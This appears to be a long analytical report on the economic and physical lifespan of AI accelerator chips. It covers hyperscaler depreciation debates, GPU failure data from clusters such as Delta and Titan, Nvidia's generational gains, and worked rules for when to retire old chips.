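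Usvyatsky also rejects the charge of fraud. Someone would have to show that managers and auditors had no reasonable basis for a useful life at the time it was chosen before it could be treated as an error. She thinks the companies' real failing may be that they chose these lives for ordinary servers and didn't reconsider them as GPUs took over. She expects companies with six-year lives to shorten them, as Amazon did. Her complaint is harder to dismiss than Burry's, because the hyperscalers publish no separate evidence for the lives of their accelerators.

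MBI Deep Dives doubts that chips' useful lives are as short as Burry claims. Like Zeoli, though, it thinks chips earn most of their money in their first few years, which would justify larger depreciation charges early on. It suspects that finance chiefs prefer straight-line depreciation partly because it keeps current profits high.

Cooper defends the companies' useful lives but also accepts that their early depreciation charges may be too low. He blames the accounting framework more than the managers. He objects that US rules don't require companies to depreciate components separately, and that companies apply a change of estimate only to future years.

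Extending the depreciation schedule of servers already in use can inflate profits even when the new estimate is right. Suppose a company depreciates a $60,000 server over four years, at $15,000 a year. After three years, it correctly decides that the server will last six years in total, so it spreads the remaining $15,000 over three more years, at $5,000 a year. If it had used six years from the start, it would have charged $10,000 a year. An investor who uses the $5,000 to estimate the cost of keeping servers running will therefore underestimate it by half. The effect disappears as the company replaces its old servers.

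Cooper's verdict is mostly about whether managers made defensible choices, not how long the chips will earn money. A careful manager could have chosen six years in 2023 and still turn out to be wrong.

### Brightman's three-year estimate

Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates tried to measure chips' earnings directly. He concluded that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, Tully reported in April 2026. Brightman considers a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly depreciation and the cost of the money tied up in it. By his figures, an H100 earned a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%. In its fourth year it lost more than $4,400, a return of minus 34%, and the losses grew in later years.

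Brightman's test is stricter than asking whether the chip is worth running, because the owner can't recover the purchase price by switching it off. His percentages imply that he measured returns against a base of about $26,000 in the second year and $13,000 in the fourth. If that base is the chip's book value, depreciation was about $6,700 a year, more than the fourth-year loss. The chip would then still have brought in more cash than it cost to run, and its owner would have had no reason to retire it unless something better could use its space and power.

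The later figures must also be partly forecasts, because the H100 came out in 2022 and even the earliest units had not finished their fourth year when Brightman published. The contracts CoreWeave describes suggest higher earnings at that age, though CoreWeave may not be typical.

Brightman's early figures support the idea that chips earn most of their money when they are new. Kshirsagar puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so a profit of $36,000 in the second year would more than pay for the chip, which could be a good investment even if its profitable life were short. That is hard to reconcile with Brightman's claim that hyperscalers lose more money on AI the more hardware they buy.

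Brightman also argues that only about a third of the hyperscalers' spending expands their capacity and that the rest maintains it. The two-thirds can't mean literal replacement, because replacing everything the companies bought in 2024 at the same price would have cost $250 billion, or 38% of their spending in 2026. Brightman may have used depreciation to estimate maintenance. Spending for 2024, 2025 and 2026 adds up to $1.3 trillion, and a three-year straight-line charge on that is $433 billion, which is two-thirds of the $650 billion for 2026. But that charge is a share of past purchases, including buildings, and not the amount companies had to spend in 2026 to keep their computing power from falling.

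### Four ways to value a chip

Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. In a November 2026 study, Rajgopal distinguishes four values a chip can have. Suppose a company bought an accelerator for $40,000 two years ago and is depreciating it over six years. It expects the chip to bring in $10,000 a year after running costs for another four years. A second-hand dealer offers $20,000 for it, and a new chip that does four times as much work costs $50,000.

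| Value | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cost | What the company paid, less the depreciation so far | $26,700 |
| Value in use | The cash the chip will help the company earn, discounted to today (here at 10% a year) | $31,700 |
| Exit value | What a buyer would pay for the chip now | $20,000 |
| Replacement value | What it would cost today to buy the same amount of computing | $12,500 |

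All four figures are correct. The company can truthfully say that the chip is worth more to it than its book value even though, as a critic could point out, the same computing would now cost less than half that value.

The defenders mostly rely on value in use. Nvidia points to busy A100s, and MBI Deep Dives to overnight jobs at YouTube, to argue that the owner can still earn something from an old chip. Rajgopal considers value in use the right measure for deciding whether to keep a chip. But outsiders can't see it, and it rests on managers' forecasts, which tend to be optimistic. Usvyatsky and Cooper defend only the way companies spread historical cost.

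Burry and Kshirsagar mostly rely on replacement value, because their main evidence is how much better the new chips are. Luria addresses exit value when he warns that chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three or four years. CoreWeave's renewed contracts are only indirect evidence of exit value, because they show the current rental rate, while a buyer would pay for all the rent a chip could still earn. Exit value matters most to lenders, because some AI companies have borrowed against their chips and a lender that seizes them will want to sell them.

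The critics' case is much stronger when competitors can easily buy the new chips, because a low replacement value then also pulls down value in use. In the example, competitors could offer the same computing from $12,500 of equipment, and the owner of the old chip would have to cut its prices to keep its customers. When new chips are scarce, competitors can't offer enough computing to push prices down that far, so the old chip keeps earning. The high rents for A100s and H100s may therefore partly reflect a shortage, and if so, they are weaker evidence about how long chips will last once supply catches up.

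Rajgopal chose Meta for his fleet study because it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its accounts easier to read, and because it has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have. He published the assumptions behind his reconstruction in a spreadsheet. He uses exit value only as a check, because Meta never sells its chips. The cash the chips help earn is also hard to isolate, because Meta's advertising income depends on its software, data and engineers as well. Public data are therefore a better guide to the age of Meta's chips than to their value to the company. In a shorter version of the study, published in Forbes, Rajgopal called for a fleet table that investors could audit.

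Even a company with an accurate depreciation schedule could be making a poor investment if its chips earn less than they cost to fund. In *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, Dubach gives a hypothetical example based on Alphabet's planned spending of about $90 billion. Over five years, depreciation would be $18 billion a year, and a 10% cost of capital would add $9 billion. If Alphabet keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it would need nearly $40 billion of extra revenue a year to cover both. By the same method, a three-year life would raise that to about $56 billion. The example treats all of the spending as short-lived, although part of it goes on buildings.

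### What the companies have done since

No hyperscaler appears to have shortened its server life or announced a large write-down of AI chips since Burry's post. When Cooper reviewed the dispute in September 2026, his only examples of a shorter life and a large early-retirement charge were Amazon's, both from months before the post. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, repeated the company's estimate of five to six years in his 2026 letter to shareholders, according to Tully. Nadella also disagreed with Burry, telling a New York audience in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

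It is too early to judge Burry's warning of massive write-downs, because his forecast runs to 2028 and few of the Blackwell chips he was worried about are two years old. A fall in market value alone also wouldn't force a write-down. In the example above, the company expects $40,000 of cash from a chip with a book value of $26,700, so American accounting rules wouldn't require a write-down even if the dealer offered only $5,000.

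## Physical life: how often chips fail under heavy load

Most of the dispute over depreciation concerns chips that still work. Kshirsagar's estimate of one to three years, however, rests partly on the claim that heavy use wears chips out. If he is right, a company that stopped buying accelerators would lose most of its computing power within a few years. Operators of large clusters have published many failure figures, but most are counts of interrupted jobs, and few are counts of chips that had to be replaced.

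### Interrupted jobs, repairable errors and dead chips

Because the accelerators in a training run depend on each other's results, a fault in one can stop the whole job. The operator then swaps in a spare server and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. Often a reset clears the fault, and sometimes a technician has to fix a loose connection or a cable. Only some faulty chips are beyond repair. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on software that keeps training jobs running, also counts interruptions that involve no fault, such as driver updates and planned maintenance.

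Accelerators store data with extra check bits, which let them correct a single wrong bit. If two bits are wrong, the chip can detect the error but not correct it, and the job usually fails. Since the Ampere generation, Nvidia's data centre chips have been able to confine such an error to the job that ran into it, stop using the bad part of the memory, and replace the faulty row of memory cells with a spare one at the next reset.

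*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes an error of this kind on an H100 at the University of Illinois in November 2024. It ended a job that had been running for almost 23 hours. The operators took the server out of service and reset it, and about 19 hours later it was accepting jobs again with the same chip.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

A much-quoted estimate that 9% of AI chips fail each year is based on Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta's paper on the project, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), attributes 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. Scaled up to a year, that gives:

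(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) = 9.1%

The data are slightly inconsistent. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, quotes a figure of 30.1% for the share of interruptions caused by GPU faults, which would be 126 interruptions rather than 148. With 126, the result is 8.2%.

The bigger problem is that the calculation counts every interruption as a dead chip. The GPU category includes errors on the links between GPUs, which a reset can often clear, and one bad chip can interrupt a job several times before anyone finds it.

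Job failure rates can be a misleading guide to how often chips die. *TrainMover* quotes a figure from Meta's research clusters, where a job on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours before it failed. At that rate, a job that ran all year would fail about 1,100 times. If every failure meant a dead chip, Meta would have to replace more GPUs in a year than the job used.

Interruption rates can also fall without any change in how long chips last. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports on a recurring training job with about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight GPUs per server. Memory faults caused 22.9% of the interruptions and faulty GPU processors 7.4%. The yearly rate for these two causes is therefore:

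2.3 × (0.229 + 0.074) × 365 ÷ 8,000 = 3.2%

That is about a third of the Llama 3 figure. The paper attributes this to earlier work on specific types of failure and the quick removal of misbehaving GPUs. It traces 37 interruptions in one category to seven servers, so counting each interruption as a separate broken machine would have overstated the damage in that category about fivefold.

A count of interruptions can also miss some failed chips, because a GPU that fails a test between jobs, or that an operator removes before it causes trouble, never interrupts a job. The 9% figure is therefore not a strict upper limit on replacements, though it is probably far too high an estimate.

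### Replacements at Delta

The H100 with the memory error belongs to Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois that researchers across the United States use. Cui and colleagues studied Delta's error logs up to March 2025 and reported how many GPUs the operators replaced.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the cluster | 448 | 608 |
| Length of the study | 895 days | 146 days |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
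| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacement rate | 0.4% a year | 0.8% a year |

There were so few replacements that chance could have affected the rates a lot. If the failures were independent, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100s and 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Even the top of the H100 range is a third of 9%.

The logs also show how many jobs failed for each GPU replaced. Most of the job failures linked to GPU errors followed invalid memory accesses, which a user's buggy code can cause. Excluding those, A100 errors caused at most 119 job failures and H100 errors at most 15, or about 30 failed jobs for each A100 replaced and seven or eight for each H100. If these ratios applied to Llama 3, the 9% would correspond to a replacement rate of 0.3% to 1.2%. The two clusters do different work, so this conversion is rough, but the result agrees with the rates at Delta.

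Delta's GPUs are under less strain than those in a large training run, which keeps its chips busy nearly all the time. The A100s were busy 51% of the time and the H100s 41%, which is fairly normal for a shared cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU training cluster, cites a median of about 52% for Microsoft's production clusters. Liquid cooling kept Delta's A100s at an average of 40°C and its H100s at 37°C, and about 98% of jobs used four GPUs or fewer. If failures rose in proportion to use, the replacement rate at full load would be about 0.7% a year for the A100s and 2% for the H100s.

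The counts also leave out Delta's testing period, when critical errors were almost ten times as frequent. Engineers call this pattern a bathtub curve, in which failures are common at first because some parts are defective, then rare for a long time, and then common again as parts wear out. An earlier paper by the same team, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), found that one GPU had caused 99% of one type of memory error on Delta's Ampere chips. Six of the 848 Ampere GPUs had double-bit errors, mostly during testing, and the team thought the operators had probably replaced them.

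If so, Delta lost about 0.7% of these GPUs once, at the start. A company that is expanding quickly always has many new chips, so its failure rate will look worse than a settled fleet's. In a stall with few new purchases, early failures would become rarer, but wear would matter more.

The H100s were more reliable than the A100s in most ways. An H100 server ran for an average of 292 hours between critical errors, against 154 for an A100 server, and the links between H100s had no errors. But the H100s' memory was less reliable, with an uncorrectable error about once every ten years per chip, against once every 32 years for the A100s. Cui and colleagues think this is mainly because the H100s have 96 gigabytes of memory and the A100s have 40. Both have the same number of spare rows for repairs. The H100s had eight failed repairs in 146 days, while the A100s had none in 895, and memory faults caused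 both H100 replacements.

A B200 has roughly twice as much memory as these H100s. At the same error rate per gigabyte, it would have an uncorrectable error about once every five years. Nvidia may have improved the memory or the repair system since, but the A100's record could still be too optimistic a guide to newer chips.

### Half of Titan's GPUs

The A100 data from Delta cover about two and a half years. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had an excellent reliability record at that age and then got much worse.

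The Titan supercomputer began operating in 2013 with 18,688 of Nvidia's K20X GPUs. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that at first about one GPU failed a week, although Titan's operators had expected one failure a day. Even if every failure had destroyed a GPU, Titan would have lost only 0.3% of its GPUs a year. Failures began to rise in July 2015. At the worst point, Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, equivalent to 23% of the machine in a year.

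In late 2016, investigators found a manufacturing fault on the card that carried the GPU. The chip was fine, but the card was hard to repair, so the laboratory had to replace the whole unit. By July 2017 it had replaced 9,500 GPUs, just over half the total. Many of those still worked, but the laboratory removed them because a model built by Nvidia predicted that they were among the most likely to fail.

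Titan ran for nearly seven years and used more than 30,000 GPUs. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses the 19,319 installed before 2016. It covers two kinds of failure, both typical of cards with failing resistors. The server lost contact with the GPU in 1,127 cases, and the GPU had a double-bit memory error in 3,093.

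Together, these failures affected 22% of the early GPUs. Without the early replacements, the share would have been higher. Both kinds of failure peaked when the GPUs were around three and a half years old, and the memory errors peaked again later. Few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onwards failed, though they had less time to do so.

Titan's failures show that a few good years don't prove a chip will last. The weak part was a resistor, so they aren't evidence that heavy computing wears out silicon in three or four years. That distinction may not matter much to the owner of a large fleet, because a defect in one design can disable thousands of identical machines at about the same age, while random failures remove only a few chips at a time. Hyperscalers buy accelerators in very large batches, so they are exposed to the same risk.

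Titan's successor, Summit, had 27,648 V100s and ran until late 2024, about six years after its launch. Its record is less useful here because published studies of its GPUs focus on memory errors rather than how many GPUs the laboratory replaced.

### How heat and heavy use damage a chip

A chip has no moving parts, but it does age. Electric current gradually shifts metal atoms in the wiring until a wire thins and breaks, and the insulation inside the transistors slowly degrades. Both processes go faster at higher temperatures. Engineers often estimate the effect with the Arrhenius equation:

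speed-up = exp((*E* ÷ *k*) × (1 ÷ *T*₁ − 1 ÷ *T*₂))

Here *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the lower and higher temperatures in kelvins, *E* is the energy needed to start the process, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a typical value, a chip at 70°C ages about twice as fast as one at 60°C. Good cooling can therefore offset much of the wear from heavy use.

Titan's cabinets had their cooling units at the bottom. The GPUs in the top third were the farthest from the cooling and the most likely to fail, as Min, Wang and Chen (2026) show in *SSH-Net*, a reanalysis of the data. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, call overheating a major reason for GPU failure. Nvidia's model for Titan used each GPU's age, position and exposure to heat to predict failures, and it was more than 90% accurate at the peak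 of the problem.

Repeated heating and cooling strains the connections between a chip and its circuit board, because the chip, the solder joints and the board expand by different amounts as they warm up. Over many cycles a joint can crack or a contact can come loose, and the GPU then loses its connection to the server. A chip that runs steadily may suffer less of this damage than one that keeps switching between full load and idle, even if the steady chip is hotter on average.

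A chip in storage avoids almost all of this wear. If owners switched off some of their accelerators during a stall and kept them dry and clean, most should still work when switched back on.

### How many chips survive

If chips fail at a constant rate, a simple formula gives the share that still work after a certain time:

survival = exp(−rate × years)

The table applies it to the rates from the studies above and to two others for comparison.

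| Yearly rate | Basis | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | A100s replaced at Delta | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.8% | H100s replaced at Delta | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| 1% | Round number | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| 3% | GPU interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job | 91% | 84% | 74% |
| 9% | GPU interruptions in the Llama 3 run | 76% | 58% | 41% |
| 33% | Average life of three years | 37% | 14% | 4% |

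If 1% of chips failed each year, a company would lose about 6% of them over a six-year depreciation schedule. At 9% a year, more than half would still be working at the end. So the 9% figure doesn't support a three-year physical life, even if a dead chip had caused every interruption in the Llama 3 run.

The formula's weakness is the constant rate. When the rate changes, the exponent is the sum of rate × years over each period. Suppose a fleet has a failure rate of 0.3% a year for two and a half years, as Titan had at first, and then 20% for the next three and a half. Zimmer and colleagues use a rate of five failures a day for the 9,188 older GPUs that stayed in Titan, which works out at about 20% a year. The share that survives six years is:

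exp(−(0.003 × 2.5 + 0.20 × 3.5)) = 49%

If the rate had stayed at 0.3%, the figure would have been 98%. After two and a half years, the owner could not have told the two fleets apart by their failure counts. Most Blackwell chips are still younger than that, so low replacement rates for them would suggest few early defects but would be little evidence of how they will hold up in years five and six.

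### The claim of one to three years

Kshirsagar's claim about wear comes from an unnamed architect at Alphabet, who said that a data centre GPU lasts one or two years, or three at most, if it is busy 60 to 70% of the time. The remark spread widely in 2024, but no failure data came with it.

If Delta's 448 A100s had lasted three years on average and failed at a constant rate, about 250 would have needed replacing during the 895-day study. The operators replaced four. Delta's GPUs were somewhat less busy than the ones the architect had in mind, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference. The architect may have meant how long GPUs stay worth using, or how long they run without a fault, and either could be much shorter than their physical life.

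Google, by contrast, has said that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are still fully in use, which is good evidence that accelerators can survive that long under heavy load. It doesn't show what share of the original TPUs are left, because a company can keep its surviving chips fully in use however many have failed. At a failure rate of 9% a year, about half would still work after eight years, so Google's statement is consistent with that rate or a much lower one. With an average life of three years, only 7% would be left. Google also designs its TPUs and their cooling together, so its experience may not carry over to Nvidia GPUs in other companies' data centres.

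The evidence against the one-to-three-year claim is strong for the A100 and good for the H100. There is much less public evidence about chips older than three years, and Titan is a reason not to assume that the early failure rates will last.

### Spare parts and software support

An owner may have to retire a chip because parts or software are no longer available. When Titan's GPUs began to fail, Nvidia had already stopped making that model and hadn't planned for so many replacements. The laboratory obtained 9,500 replacements only because suppliers found old stock or made more, and it couldn't replace the rest of the GPUs.

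It dealt with the remaining old GPUs by changing which jobs ran on them. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 nodes would run for an average of 11 hours between failures if all its GPUs were old, and 57 hours if all were new. From July 2017, the scheduler gave the largest jobs more of the new GPUs and sent small jobs and jobs that didn't need a GPU to the less reliable nodes. The owner of an ageing AI fleet could similarly use its least reliable chips for inference, where one failure affects only a few requests.

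With quick repairs and some spare machines, even a large job can keep running despite frequent faults. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on all 608 of Delta's H100s. To be available 99.9% of the time, the job needed 5% more GPUs as spares if a failed server took 2.2 hours to recover, but only 2% more if recovery took five minutes. Physical ageing would therefore raise the cost of restarting large training runs after a stall before it made restarting them impossible.

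Titan stayed in service until 2019. HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019) reports that it still ranked 12th among the world's supercomputers that June, and quotes Titan's operations manager as saying that its components were seven years old. Many of its GPUs were newer than that.

Software support can also end while a chip still works. Programs use Nvidia's GPUs through a software platform called CUDA. In 2025, eight years after the V100 came out, Nvidia dropped that chip's generation, Volta, from CUDA 13. A V100 still runs with CUDA 12, but its owner will gradually lose access to new AI software that requires CUDA 13. Even so, the V100s on Sarı's list were still for rent more than a year after the change.

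If Nvidia supports later generations for the same length of time, the A100 will lose support in about 2028 and the H100 in about 2030. Support runs from a chip's release, not its purchase, so a company that installed H100s in 2025 would get only five years of support, a year less than a six-year depreciation schedule.

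## Obsolescence: when a working chip is worth switching off

If few chips fail in their first years, most will still work when their owners retire them. When to do so depends on how much better the new chips are, what they cost, and whether the data centre has power to spare.

### Nvidia's yearly releases

Nvidia released a new generation of chips about every two years from Ampere in 2020 to Blackwell in 2024. In 2024 it said it would release a new AI chip every year. The blog post *Depreciation* (2025) traces this habit of frequent releases to Nvidia's early days in computer graphics, when it released a better chip every six months and all but one of more than thirty rival startups disappeared.

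| Chip | First sales | Change from the chip before |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200) | Late 2024 | New design |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2025 | Upgrade |
| Rubin | 2026 | New chip, closely related to Blackwell |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 (planned) | Upgrade |
| Feynman | 2028 (planned) | New design |

Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about a sixth of Nvidia's revenue (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The biggest cloud companies got Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Huang resigned as chief executive that November, but Nvidia told investors a few days later that its roadmap was on track.

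Some yearly upgrades are small. On paper, the GB300 has the same memory speed and 8-bit performance as the GB200. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes Rubin as an extension of Blackwell and Feynman as a completely new architecture. Engineers had to rewrite Hopper's low-level programs for Blackwell, but Blackwell's run on Rubin. Moving from Blackwell to Rubin therefore takes less work than moving from Hopper to Blackwell did, which makes Blackwell easier to replace.

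### How much better each generation is

Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch measures performance as a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, so switching to numbers with fewer bits doesn't by itself count as an improvement.

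Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on H100s, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. An A100 gave about 0.65 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, a GB200 1.8 times and a GB300 2.3 times.

For inference, the gains can be much larger than the increase in peak speed. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran the open model DeepSeek R1 on several generations of chips for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They counted the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) each chip produced per dollar of total cost, including the purchase price. Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper when each user received 40 tokens a second, and 65 times as many at 116 tokens a second.

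The ratio varies so much because a chip serves many users at once. In a larger group, more users share each read of the model from memory, but each user waits longer. In a test that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output by a factor of 30. Blackwell racks link 72 GPUs at full speed and Hopper servers link only eight, so Blackwell can give fast answers to much larger groups. An old chip can serve very few users when it runs close to its top speed per user, which makes the new chip's advantage look very large. The figure of 9.7 is more useful because a typical provider of this model served it at around 35 tokens a second.

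Even a 9.7-fold advantage in cost per token makes Blackwell a serious threat to the H100. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the full cost of owning an H100 at $1.42 an hour. If competition pushed the price of tokens down to what they cost to make on Blackwell, an H100 doing this work would earn $1.42 ÷ 9.7, or about 15 cents an hour, which might not cover its running costs. H100s earn far more than that, partly because Blackwell chips have been scarce and probably also because much of their work isn't like this test. A model small enough to fit on one server should gain much less from a 72-GPU rack.

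Rubin does about 3.5 times as many 4-bit or 8-bit operations per second as the GB200, but only 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Rubin draws up to 2,300 watts and the GB200 draws 1,200, so at full power Rubin does about 1.8 times as many 4-bit or 8-bit operations per watt, but slightly fewer 16-bit operations per watt.

Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's tests of a pre-production Rubin rack with their own July 2026 results for Blackwell. The table sets these measurements beside the specifications and Nvidia's claims.

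| Comparison | Basis | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 over H100, per dollar | Peak speed | 1.8× |
| Blackwell over Hopper, tokens per dollar | Test by Patel and colleagues | 9.7× at 40 tokens a second, 65× at 116 |
| Rubin over GB200, per watt | Peak speed | 1.8× at 4 or 8 bits, 0.8× at 16 bits |
| Rubin over GB300, tokens per megawatt | CoreWeave's test | About 2× up to 100 tokens a second, 4× at 200 |
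| Rubin over GB200, tokens per dollar | CoreWeave's test | About 1.5× up to 100 tokens a second, 3× at 200 to 250 |
| Rubin over GB200, tokens per megawatt | Nvidia's headline figure | 10× |
| Rubin over GB300, tokens per megawatt | Nvidia's claim for AI agents | Up to 30× |

Nvidia's tenfold figure is accurate, but it applies at 150 tokens a second, where the gap is widest, and the GB200 in the comparison ran software from 2025. The 30-fold claim, from Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, covers long tasks by AI agents, which benefit more from Rubin's faster memory, and it probably also applies at one favourable speed. Such claims aren't always exaggerated. In 2024 Huang promised that Blackwell would be up to 30 times as fast as the H100 at inference, and Patel and colleagues later measured a 98-fold gain at 116 tokens a second. But an owner who serves users at ordinary speeds will get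 only a fraction of such a gain.

The same divergence explains the difference between two growth figures that Epoch AI reported in November 2026. Over a year, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the older chips all stayed in service and got no faster, they provided 38% of the computing power and 22% of the agentic capacity by the end of the year. The chips added that year would then have had about 2.25 times as much agentic capacity per H100-equivalent as the older ones (3.6 ÷ 1.6).

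### Two rules for retiring a chip

An owner can't get back the price of an old chip by switching it off. If the site has spare power, the owner should therefore keep the chip running as long as:

rent > running cost

"Rent" here means what a chip earns per hour, whether a customer pays to use it or the owner runs its own products on it. Running cost covers electricity, cooling and upkeep.

If the site has no spare power, an old chip takes up power that a new one could use. The owner should replace it only if the new chip earns more per kilowatt after paying for itself:

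(new rent − new running cost − new capital charge) ÷ new power > (old rent − old running cost) ÷ old power

The capital charge is the new chip's price spread over its working hours, plus a return on the money tied up in it. The old chip has no such charge because the owner has already paid for it. If the owner could sell the old chip, the case for replacing it would be somewhat stronger.

Suppose an old chip uses 1 kW, earns $2.00 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run. A new chip uses 2 kW, costs $0.80 an hour to run and has a capital charge of $1.90 an hour.

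| Per hour | Old chip | New chip earning $8 | New chip earning $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $2.00 | $8.00 | $5.00 |
| Running cost | $0.40 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Capital charge | – | $1.90 | $1.90 |
| What is left | $1.60 | $5.30 | $2.30 |
| What is left per kW | $1.60 | $2.65 | $1.15 |

Replacing the old chip is worthwhile only at rents above $5.90 an hour, so it makes sense at $8 but not at $5. If the site had spare power, the new chip would be worth buying at any rent above $2.70, and the old one would keep running next to it. Between $2.70 and $5.90, the new chip is therefore a good investment only if the old one doesn't have to be switched off to make room for it.

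The decision also depends on the general level of rents. Suppose the new chip does four times the work of the old one and always earns four times the rent, and rents for both fall.

| Old chip's rent | New chip's rent | Old chip, left per kW | New chip, left per kW | Best choice on a full site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $8.00 | $1.60 | $2.65 | Replace |
| $0.95 | $3.80 | $0.55 | $0.55 | Either |
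| $0.60 | $2.40 | $0.20 | −$0.15 | Keep the old chip |
| $0.30 | $1.20 | −$0.10 | −$0.75 | Switch off, buy nothing |

The old chip isn't worth replacing when its rent is below $0.95. Below about $0.68, the new chip isn't worth buying even for an empty site. But the old chip keeps running until its rent falls to $0.40, so falling rents stop purchases of new chips well before they lead operators to switch off old ones.

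Real figures for the GB200 and Rubin give a similar result. Ibarra and colleagues put the full hourly cost of owning a GB200 at $1.84 and a Rubin at $3.57. At ordinary speeds, Rubin's cost per token is about two-thirds of the GB200's, which implies that it produces about 2.9 times as many tokens per hour. If a GB200 costs 50 cents an hour to run, replacing it on a full site pays only if it now earns more than $2.00 to $2.60 an hour, depending on Rubin's power setting. That is more than the GB200's full cost, so rents would have to be high to justify the switch. For fast answers, Rubin's cost per token is about a third of the GB200's, and the threshold drops to about 65 cents an hour. A company that sells fast answers should therefore replace its GB200s much sooner than one that runs bulk jobs overnight.

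The owner of a full site may also be able to expand it. If the owner in the first example could add power and space for $0.30 per kilowatt-hour on top of normal running costs, expanding would be better than removing chips that clear $1.60. The limit on power and space matters most when a new grid connection takes years.

Some old sites can't take the new chips without a refit. A full Blackwell rack draws over 100 kW, which many data centres couldn't handle, so Nvidia also sold a less dense version. Chu and colleagues note that Nvidia offers no such version of the Rubin rack. In the example, replacement at $8 an hour would no longer be worthwhile if a refit added more than $2.10 an hour to the cost of each new chip.

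Owners can also run chips more slowly. Several hyperscalers and AI developers already limit the power of their GPUs because the last few percent of speed takes a disproportionate amount of electricity. At a site with no spare power, slowing the old chips can free enough for some new ones.

### What happened to Bitcoin mining machines

Bitcoin mining shows how quickly computing hardware can become obsolete when the first rule applies in its simplest form. Miners run specialised machines that compete to win newly issued coins. The network issues coins at a set rate, however many machines compete, so each machine's income depends on its share of the total:

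income per day = (speed of the machine ÷ speed of all machines) × coins issued per day × price of a coin

Suppose a cryptocurrency mining machine earns $10 a day and uses $4 of electricity, and the combined speed of all mining machines doubles every year. If the coin price stays constant, the machine earns $5 a day after one year and just under $4 after 16 months. The owner should then switch it off, even though it still works as well as it did on the first day.

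The blog post *Depreciation* cites an estimate that mining machines have an economic life of 16 months, though the companies that owned them depreciated them over five years. It also shows why the calculation has to include running costs. Paul Butler counted machines as obsolete when they stopped earning any coins, and found that recent ones lasted about four years. Alex de Vries and Christian Stoll compared the value of the coins with the cost of electricity and got five quarters.

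AI chips would behave much the same way if customers spent a fixed amount on AI. In the example above, the old chip earns $2.00 an hour. If the world's agentic capacity grew to 4.6 times its current level and total spending stayed the same, the chip's rent for agentic work would fall to about $0.43 an hour within a year, just above its running cost.

But spending on AI can grow. Bitcoin miners who add machines compete for the same number of coins, whereas extra AI chips can do extra work that people will pay for. Lower prices bring in new uses, and demand can grow even when prices don't fall. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Owners can also move an old AI chip to another kind of work, which they can't do with a mining machine.

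AI would become more like Bitcoin mining if demand levelled off while companies kept installing new chips. If they stopped buying chips too, an old chip would keep its share of the work. Likewise, at a constant coin price, a mining machine becomes obsolete only because other miners add faster ones.

### Could Nvidia give Hoppers away?

Huang said that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away." As a forecast of new sales, that was nearly right. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $23 billion on new H100s and H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) in the third quarter of 2024, and about $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

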